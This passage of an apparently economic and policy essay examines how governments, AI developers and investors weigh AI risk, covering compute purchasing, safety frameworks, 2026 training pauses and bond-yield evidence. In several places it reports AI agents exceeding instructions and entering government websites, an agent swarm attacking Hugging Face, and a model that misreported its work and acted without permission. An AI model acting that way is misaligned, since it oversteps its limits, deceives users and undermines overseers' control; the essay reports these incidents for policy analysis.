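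So the Arrow-Lind theorem supports taking financial risks to fund research, but not risking a catastrophe. A program to build more capable models may involve both kinds of risk, and citing the theorem in its favor addresses only the financial one. The public can share the loss if the program wastes $10 billion, but if it raises the chance of a catastrophe, everyone bears that risk in full.

The same reasoning gives a government grounds to pay extra for measures that help in a disaster. Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025), in *Stress discounting*, value public projects in just two scenarios. In the normal one, consumption grows by 2% a year. In the catastrophic one, which has a 4.36% chance, consumption immediately halves and then barely grows, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to begin with. They compare two projects that each cost 1 today and pay an average of 3 in fifty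 years:

- **The safe project** pays 3 in both scenarios. It is worth 0.82 today, so the government should reject it.
- **The protective project** pays 2.9 in the normal scenario and 5.2 in the catastrophe. It is worth 1.12, so the government should accept it.

A government that considers only average benefits would treat the two projects alike. Cherbonnier and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, partly to match interest rates and returns in financial markets, so 4.36% isn't a forecast. Their method also uses total consumption, which could mislead a government planning for AI. If a take-off made the country richer while wages collapsed, the method would undervalue payments to displaced workers because it would treat those years as prosperous. The government would need to use the incomes of the people it was trying to protect.

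A developer will value protection against catastrophe less than a government does, because the developer's owners have capped losses. It may take less risk than a government in research, but it is likely to take more risk where a catastrophe is possible.

### Powers that firms lack

A government and a firm can be equally averse to risk and still have reason to act differently, because the government can compel others. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% while five developers race, and would fall to 4.8% if one of them slowed down but to 2% if a law slowed all five. The law could then be worthwhile even if no developer would benefit from slowing down alone. A government has less of this advantage when the main danger comes from developers abroad.

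A firm can also sell its AI division, move abroad or close, and if it fails, competitors can hire its staff and serve its customers. An economy can gain a great deal from firms that gamble. Suppose each of 100 startups has a 20% chance of multiplying its investors' money by ten and otherwise loses all of it. An investor who puts an equal amount into each doubles their money on average and may want every startup to take the gamble, though a manager whose career depends on one startup may prefer something safer. Citizens can't diversify in this way, because they live under one national government at a time, and it can't close down and let a competitor take over. Countries can learn from each other's policies, but this helps little against a catastrophe that crosses borders.

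Firms don't always judge risk well, even by their owners' standards. Gollier (2024), in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, describes the common mistake of demanding the same return from every project, based on the company's average cost of capital. A retailer that does this will demand the same return from a speculative AI product as from another shop, so it will take on too many risky projects and too few safe ones.

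### What officials owe to citizens

Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, argues that officials have a special duty to weigh consequences. People may reasonably favor their friends or follow their hearts in private life, but officials who do so in office fail the public. He also considers it irresponsible for officials to follow a moral rule regardless of what happens. His later *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* grounds this duty in the responsibilities of people who serve in public capacities.

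Officials also know less than private individuals about particular cases. Goodin's example is a law requiring seat belts. Officials know that seat belts save more people than they kill, but not which few drivers would be saved by being thrown clear of a burning car, so they have to make one rule for everyone. General rules also have advantages, since people can learn them, plan around them and often follow them without costly enforcement.

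An AI regulator is in much the same position. It may know that tests before release prevent accidents on average, without knowing which developers would have been careful anyway. So it has to require tests from all of them, and careful developers pay for some tests they didn't need. A developer, by contrast, can tailor its precautions to each model. Goodin's reasoning therefore favors broad public rules that last for years and fits poorly with policies that change with each new forecast, unless the government has announced in advance what would trigger a change.

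Deciding which forecast to use is harder for a government, because it answers to people who disagree about the odds. Suppose it is considering a public data-center program. In a take-off, investors would gain 10 units from the program and workers would lose 12. If progress is slow, investors would lose 12 and workers would gain 10 from the construction jobs. Investors think take-off has an 80% chance, while workers give slow progress an 80% chance. Each group expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so both support the program. But the country loses 2 in either scenario, so an official who uses a single set of odds and counts both groups equally has to reject the program even though everyone wants it.

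Averaging the forecasts can't solve this. The economist Philippe Mongin proved that when citizens differ in both their probabilities and their values, no acceptable method of combining their judgments can always respect their unanimous preferences. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, finds that even when a group can share risks efficiently, the beliefs that best represent it generally depend on its wealth, so an official has no single set of odds to adopt.

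This sort of disagreement gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions based on controversial beliefs. But someone who fears a catastrophe hasn't agreed to run the risk either, and if the government doesn't intervene, developers decide how much risk that person runs, based on their own forecasts. Whether this matters depends on whether a state is as responsible for harm it allows as for harm it causes. Goodin's emphasis on consequences suggests that it is. Many liberals would disagree, and better forecasts won't resolve that disagreement.

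### The case against acting on contested forecasts

Even if governments ought in principle to be more careful than firms about catastrophes, they may do more harm than good when they try. Interest groups may capture the process. From 1997 to 2012, Norway required riskier public projects to earn a higher return, with rates from 3.5% to 8%. Gollier cites a 2012 official report warning that interested parties could choose assumptions to get the answer they wanted. Norway moved to a single rate of 4%. France still adjusts for risk, and according to Gollier's personal anecdotes, lobbyists for industries that depend heavily on economic growth have periodically tried to undo the adjustment.

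Estimates of the chance of a take-off would be easier to manipulate than estimates of a railway's risk, because there are no past take-offs to check them against. A developer can promote forecasters who expect slow progress if it wants to avoid regulation. If it wants to keep out smaller rivals, it can warn that take-off is near and ask for licensing rules that only it can afford to meet.

Another danger is the scale of a government's mistakes. If a firm wrongly abandons a medical AI, patients can turn to its competitors, but a government that wrongly forbids such systems denies them to every patient in the country. Fisher's point about pollution applies here too, since a larger population doesn't dilute the harm from a bad rule. That point therefore supports caution about national restrictions on AI as much as caution about AI itself.

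Rules can also be hard to correct. In 2003 the White House budget office told American agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% when weighing future benefits. Gollier notes that the office didn't say when to use each. The first Trump administration chose 7% for climate policy, which greatly reduced the official estimate of the harm from carbon emissions. The office didn't replace the guidance until 2023, when it adopted a rate of 2%. Cherbonnier and colleagues report that a presidential order in January 2025 required the office to bring back the 2003 version.

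These objections are strong against complicated rules that require officials to quantify take-off, but weaker against simple measures such as hiring experts, testing models or reserving money for an emergency. Inaction doesn't protect a government from lobbyists either, since developers who profit from weak rules will lobby to keep them weak. A legislature can reduce the danger of a lasting mistake by giving a restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make the case again. But an expiry date also gives opponents a chance to block a rule that is working, and it can't undo harm that has already occurred.

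### Evidence that would change minds

Evidence on how investors price AI research could settle part of the argument about public funding. Arrow and Lind's case for it would be stronger if investors demanded much higher returns from a project merely because it might fail for reasons specific to it, since that would mean they were spreading risk badly. Their case would be weaker if publicly funded projects mostly succeeded and failed along with AI companies' shares, because taxpayers would then be bearing a risk that rises and falls with the economy.

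For catastrophes, the most useful evidence would be how far serious AI incidents spread. If they stayed within one company or industry even as AI became more capable, the losses would look more like those taxpayers can share, and governments could tolerate more risk. If one fault repeatedly disabled hospitals, banks and power grids at once, governments should tolerate less. A long run without serious incidents would be weaker evidence, because an AI that hides its goals could produce the same record.

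Opponents of government action should reconsider if regulators tighten and loosen AI rules as the evidence changes and smaller developers keep their share of the market. Supporters should reconsider if dangerous work moves abroad or restrictions stay in force years after the danger behind them has passed.

Forecasters with good records might also come to agree on the odds. If citizens accepted those odds, they would still want different things from AI, but Mongin's impossibility result would no longer apply. Their representatives would then have an ordinary political disagreement about who should benefit and who should bear the burdens.

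## How AI developers decide what to build and when to slow down

AI developers also have to act before forecasters agree. They order compute a year or two before they can use it, and they sometimes have only weeks to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. A developer's owners and lenders bear most of the loss if it buys the wrong amount of compute, but much of the loss from releasing a dangerous model falls on the public.

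### How much compute to buy

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little compute. It was a fair question, because Amodei expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within one to two years. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei replied he was much less sure when the technology would bring in money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one year after the breakthrough, or two, or conceivably five. If AI discovers a drug, for example, companies still have to get it approved and manufacture it.

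A developer needs one to two years to build or reserve a data center. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate it could soon justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year. But if Anthropic bought that much and its revenue was only $800 billion, CEO Dario Amodei said, "no hedge on Earth" could save it from bankruptcy. His revenue forecast could easily be off by more than that. Revenue of $10 billion would reach $1 trillion after two years of tenfold growth, but only $250 billion after two years of fivefold growth. So Anthropic buys less compute and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

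This is a version of the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a developer loses 50 cents of profit on each dollar of demand it can't meet, and a full dollar on each dollar of compute it can't use. Let *F* be the chance that demand turns out lower than the amount it has already ordered. One more dollar of compute then loses $1 with probability *F* and gains 50 cents with probability 1 − *F*. The developer should keep ordering as long as

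0.5 × (1 − *F*) > 1 × *F*

which is true until *F* reaches one-third. So it should buy enough for the 33rd percentile of its demand forecast and expect to run short two times out of three. If it can resell unused compute for 60 cents on the dollar, it loses only 40 cents on each unused dollar. The limit rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about the 56th percentile.

Suppose the developer thinks ten levels of demand are equally likely: $50, $100, $150, $200, $300, $400, $500, $700, $900 and $1,000 billion. The average is $430 billion. Being able to resell compute raises the amount the developer should buy from $200 billion to $400 billion.

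The newsvendor rule treats all lost dollars alike, but Amodei worries about a loss that would end the company. Suppose the developer fails if it loses more than $100 billion on unused compute, and its owners then lose another $500 billion in future profits. It should now buy $150 billion of compute if it can't resell what it doesn't use, and $300 billion if it can. Limited liability is a reason to buy more, since lenders and suppliers absorb whatever a failed company can't pay.

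### Why Google and Meta worry about buying too little

Executives at Google and Meta have said that investing too little in AI is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater, partly because Google could use spare data centers for other purposes. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it riskier to build too slowly and miss superintelligence. Ma reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest up to $185 billion in 2026, and Meta up to $135 billion.

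These executives could have the same forecast as Amodei and still be right to buy more. Pichai is in effect arguing that the resale value is higher, and Zuckerberg that running short costs more, because Meta may never win back a customer or a lead it loses now. If each dollar of unmet demand eventually loses the developer $2 instead of 50 cents, it should buy up to the 67th percentile without resale and the 83rd with it. Both companies also make large profits from advertising, so they could survive a mistake that would ruin Anthropic.

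*The best amount of compute to buy, in billions of dollars, for the ten invented levels of demand.*

| Developer | No resale | Resale at 60 cents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fails if it loses more than $100 billion | 150 | 300 |
| Can survive any loss | 200 | 400 |
| Can survive any loss, and loses $2 per dollar of unmet demand | 500 | 900 |

Resale is less reassuring than the table suggests. If one developer has too much compute because customers want less AI than everyone expected, its rivals will be selling too, and the price may be far below 60 cents. Pichai's alternative uses are safer because they depend less on the market for chips. Amodei also suspects that some rivals haven't done this kind of calculation and are "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". Their spending alone can't show whether he is right, since either a careful estimate or enthusiasm could lead to the same purchase.

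AI developers do sometimes run short of compute. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its new Astra model was using so much of it, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

### Anthropic's commitments and its cash

Anthropic is cautious only by comparison. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that, according to the company's October prospectus, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to compute. In a November filing, Anthropic put its future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That was nearly seven times its cash before the share sale and more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion.

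This is consistent with what Amodei said in February, because the $1 trillion in his example was for a single year, while long contracts spread the payments. The danger depends on when the payments are due. If Anthropic owed the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, and another quarter like that would close the gap. But if the payments fell within five years and growth stopped, the company would be short by $112 billion a year. Its $131 billion would last about 14 months, even if it had no other expenses.

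Anthropic is betting heavily on fast growth, with some protection in case revenue comes late. That protection reduces the company's profit if demand grows as quickly as Amodei hopes, but keeps it solvent if demand grows more slowly. The public gains little from it directly.

Large commitments also make it more expensive to slow down later, because a developer has to pay for a data center whether or not it is training a model there. Anthropic's commitments come to about $10 billion every six weeks on the ten-year schedule. The company wouldn't lose all of that in a six-week delay, since it could use the chips to serve customers or run experiments. But the more compute a developer has bought for training, the more its investors will object if the training stops.

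### Safety frameworks as plans with triggers

The leading developers have safety frameworks that set out in advance when they would hold a model back. They test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before going further. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three of these frameworks. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The versions examined in the paper included firm commitments to stop development or withhold a model if the safeguards weren't ready, and they named who would decide.

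Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks for dealing with one kind of hazard at a time, inside one company. They have no triggers for a model that copies itself out of the company but can't improve itself further, or for AI agents that commit crimes on a large scale. They also contain little about what developers, governments and cloud companies would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public register where each of them would file its plans for specified scenarios. Developers might also post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own triggers were met. The bonds would have to be very large, because a developer that expects to earn $5 billion by ignoring a trigger won't stop to save a $1 billion bond.

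A developer can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

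That argument is serious, and the earlier example of a developer choosing between racing and stopping led to the same conclusion. But it also means that the trigger was weakest when it was most needed, when a model was dangerous and rivals were close behind. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's earlier policy already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold without them. With that exception, the policy was a forecast of what the company would do if competition allowed.

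In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It gave this evidence and the attack on Hugging Face as the two reasons for new safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did, which is more than critics of voluntary frameworks might expect. But the delay was short. Within four weeks OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and use was so heavy that the company ran short of compute.

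### The letter from the developers' own staff

The attack on Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to stop some of its training in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Later that month, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

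The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. So, without calling for a pause, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

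The open letter asks for the option to slow AI development. If governments learn how to verify what is happening in each other's data centers, they can agree on a slowdown later, and if AI progress stalls, they will have lost only the cost of the research. The letter is a warning, so it protects nobody until a government acts on it. It also required little of the companies. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but only for "some point in the future" when AI development might be accelerating too much.

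By September executives were talking about slowing down much sooner. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that the rivals might not agree. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

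Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Developers give outside experts the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises.
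2. **Coordination among democracies:** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Without the evaluators, no developer could be sure that the others were keeping to a joint limit, though the evaluators don't slow development themselves.

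### OpenAI holds back a model

At the end of September OpenAI went further than it had in the summer and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

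A week earlier OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On the day it canceled the release, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for developers to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documents would be as rigorous as the safety cases engineers prepare for aircraft, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal.

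Most of these decisions came after agents had attacked Hugging Face or entered government websites, or after a model had done badly in tests. Only the August decision clearly involved a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand. Developers can evidently slow down without one, but waiting for an incident is a poor strategy if an AI hides its goals, as Kokotajlo fears.

OpenAI lost about a month of sales of a better model. It released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

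### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

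Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

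The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect can be this small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep testing new methods on existing models, and they will probably start the January run with better methods than they would have used in November.

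The waiting periods could matter more if developers kept to them throughout a take-off. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

*Estimated delay from each waiting period.*

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
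|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The effect is modest because developers would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day rule would add about four months, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. These figures come from one group's highly uncertain model, but a different model would have to be far more favorable to turn 14 days into a year.

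The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop. Häggström assumes that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities, so a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

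Much of this criticism is fair, but the two-to-three-day figure measures only how much the delay slows capabilities. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next model exists. If Anthropic fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the weights, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrives on the same day it would have otherwise. Outsiders will need to know what the company fixed, and embedded evaluators are most likely to be able to tell them.

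Some readers doubt that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators could also settle whether the delay is real.

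### Who benefits from each delay

A developer sometimes has good commercial reasons for safety. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI as well as the public, because business customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and acts without permission. The cancellation was closer to ordinary quality control than to a hedge, since the faults had already appeared in testing. Better protection for Anthropic's model weights is a hedge for both the company and the public. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack other people, and could also erase much of the lead that Anthropic's investors have paid for.

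Acts that cost the developer money and mainly protect others are better evidence of concern for the public. In October Amodei gave several examples, including holding back the Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The 14-day wait is another example, because Anthropic gives up a little speed and everyone gets the main benefit, a slower take-off. But it is a very small hedge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and adds that at other times it doesn't.

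Like the $50 billion safeguard in the earlier example, a delay can be worth far more to the public than to a developer's owners. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have raised its revenue by a fifth. At the third quarter's rate, a six-week delay would lose the company about $1.6 billion in sales. If each life is valued at $10 million, the delay is worth more than that to the country if it cuts the chance of extinction by one in two million. For the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, the same cut is worth about $500,000. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so this doesn't prove that the delay was worthwhile.

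Anthropic's shareholders didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost the company little, or that a safer model would sell better. Either would suggest that the delay was not a great sacrifice. However, one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and unconfirmed rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend.

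### How much competition explains

If competition were the main obstacle to caution, developers would take small precautions alone, take larger ones only when their rivals did the same, and ask for rules that bind everyone. That is largely what they have done. Anthropic invited evaluators in without waiting for others, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it would slow down further only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also told investors that it planned to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. In September Amodei had warned that this process could become too fast for humans to control. A competing company can hold both positions sincerely, since it may want every developer to slow down but not want to do so alone.

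A developer also loses less ground by delaying if its rivals delay too. A developer that is three months ahead gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks, and one that is a month ahead loses its lead entirely. But if the rival also waits six weeks, the order doesn't change. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its pause as costly and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Even without an agreement,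 each company may have lost less ground than it would have by delaying alone.

Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, but he wouldn't want to stop even if everyone else did, because he believes AI could bring great benefits and developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He believes Anthropic reduces the danger by staying at the frontier, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice.

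One LessWrong commenter puts rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic is the first to build superintelligence and 60% if a rival is. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it carries on and has even odds of being first, the chance is 70%. But Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race, as Amodei admits. If the extra speed lowers both probabilities by more than ten points, Anthropic should stop. Nobody has measured that effect. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it doesn't show that they copy enough to make up for the faster race.

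Mowshowitz thinks they don't, because even the industry's best practices are far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the example has less influence. This weakens the case for leading the race, and a company that accepted second place could delay for much longer than six weeks.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project thinks this will take many years, longer than America's lead over China allows. So it wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China, such as Plan A, and to resume only if it can't get one. Amodei's plan might be enough if alignment needs another year or two of careful work and governments impose much longer delays than Anthropic has accepted alone, but neither company's delay makes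 much difference if alignment needs ten years.

New rules would show how much of the developers' haste comes from competition. Amodei has asked for a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds, but did not specify them. Once a legislature proposes a rule that would bind all developers, none of them can still object that it would be slowing down alone. A developer could still object that foreign rivals would catch up, and the strength of that objection depends on how far behind those rivals are.

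## Whether investors and other firms hedge

Banks and pension funds can't slow AI down, but they can pay for some protection against both a take-off and a stall. In a take-off, their customers might lose their wages and whole industries might lose their business. In a stall, AI shares could crash and drag down much of the stock market. Few investors or firms publish how they have prepared for either, so most of the evidence comes from market prices, above all the interest rates on government bonds.

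### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. Either way, they will lend only at a higher rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to test whether investors expect transformative AI. In its simplest form, the rule is

r = ρ + m + γ × g

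Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and g is the growth rate of consumption. As in Jones's models, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 1% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, the real interest rate rises to 31%.

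Investors would demand 31% only if they were certain. If they see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% in five years, the yield on a ten-year bond rises from 2% to only about 3.7%. Even if a take-off made the bond worthless, a 20% chance of one could add no more than about 2.2 points, because the bond would keep at least 80% of its value. A smaller acceleration would barely show in yields. If AI has a 14% chance of raising growth from 2% to 3.5%, roughly what the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect from rapid progress, it adds about 0.2 points, and bond yields can move that much in a fortnight for other reasons.

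Using data from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, but forecasters expected nothing close to 30% growth in any of those countries. The relationship fails if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbors, or if AI brings new goods that keep extra money valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth is not a single thing.

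Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test in a 2023 forum post, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), which discusses why interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

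### The rise in rates during 2026

Rates then rose, and by August real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, according to *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the rise in ten-year American yields since February was in real rates rather than expected inflation. In early December, ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026).

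If the normal rate is 2% and AI explains all of the extra 0.95 points, they would correspond to a 12% chance of the take-off in the example above, close to the economists' 14% for rapid progress. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank ING that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expect faster growth. Inflation and government deficits matter more. If AI explains only a fifth of the extra 0.95 points, the implied chance of take-off falls to about 2.5%.

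AI can also raise interest rates without anybody expecting a take-off, because companies borrow heavily to build data centers. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) examines a week in November when AI shares fell sharply. If AI had been holding bond yields up, they should have fallen too, but they hardly moved, so Brooks attributes the high yields to deficits. Yields did fall in an episode three weeks earlier. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day, to 5.10%, despite two new inflation reports that would normally have raised it. Both episodes are too short to establish whether AI is holding yields up.

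### Bond yields around new models

Comparing many dates is a better way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves bonds. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, then repeated this with 30 days on each side. To estimate how often chance alone would produce the same pattern, it drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each year as there were releases.

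Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. Random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, and 13% of the time in the longer window.

Andrews and Farboodi then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate the releases. Forecasters moved their date for general AI closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. Random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. If faster AI means faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, the interest-rate test predicts a rise instead.

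This is reasonably good evidence that something happens to bonds around these releases. There was still a drop when Andrews and Farboodi left out any three dates, though it was sometimes no longer statistically significant. But the sample is small, and many of the dates are close together. Sixteen fall in 2025, so with the longer window, a typical trading day that year fell within the windows of about four releases. Nvidia's shares also showed no clear pattern, which is odd because the company sells chips to several of these developers and good news about AI should have helped its shares.

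Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, ran a similar test on 47 releases, including many more open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and barely changed on average across all 47. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it away, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most interesting result. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how capable it is. Alternatively, the release dates may coincide with other news.

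### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest model, Andrews and Farboodi's results imply that each release lowered investors' expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the probability. It is hard to believe that a series of improving models made investors that much more pessimistic about growth or that much less worried about extinction.

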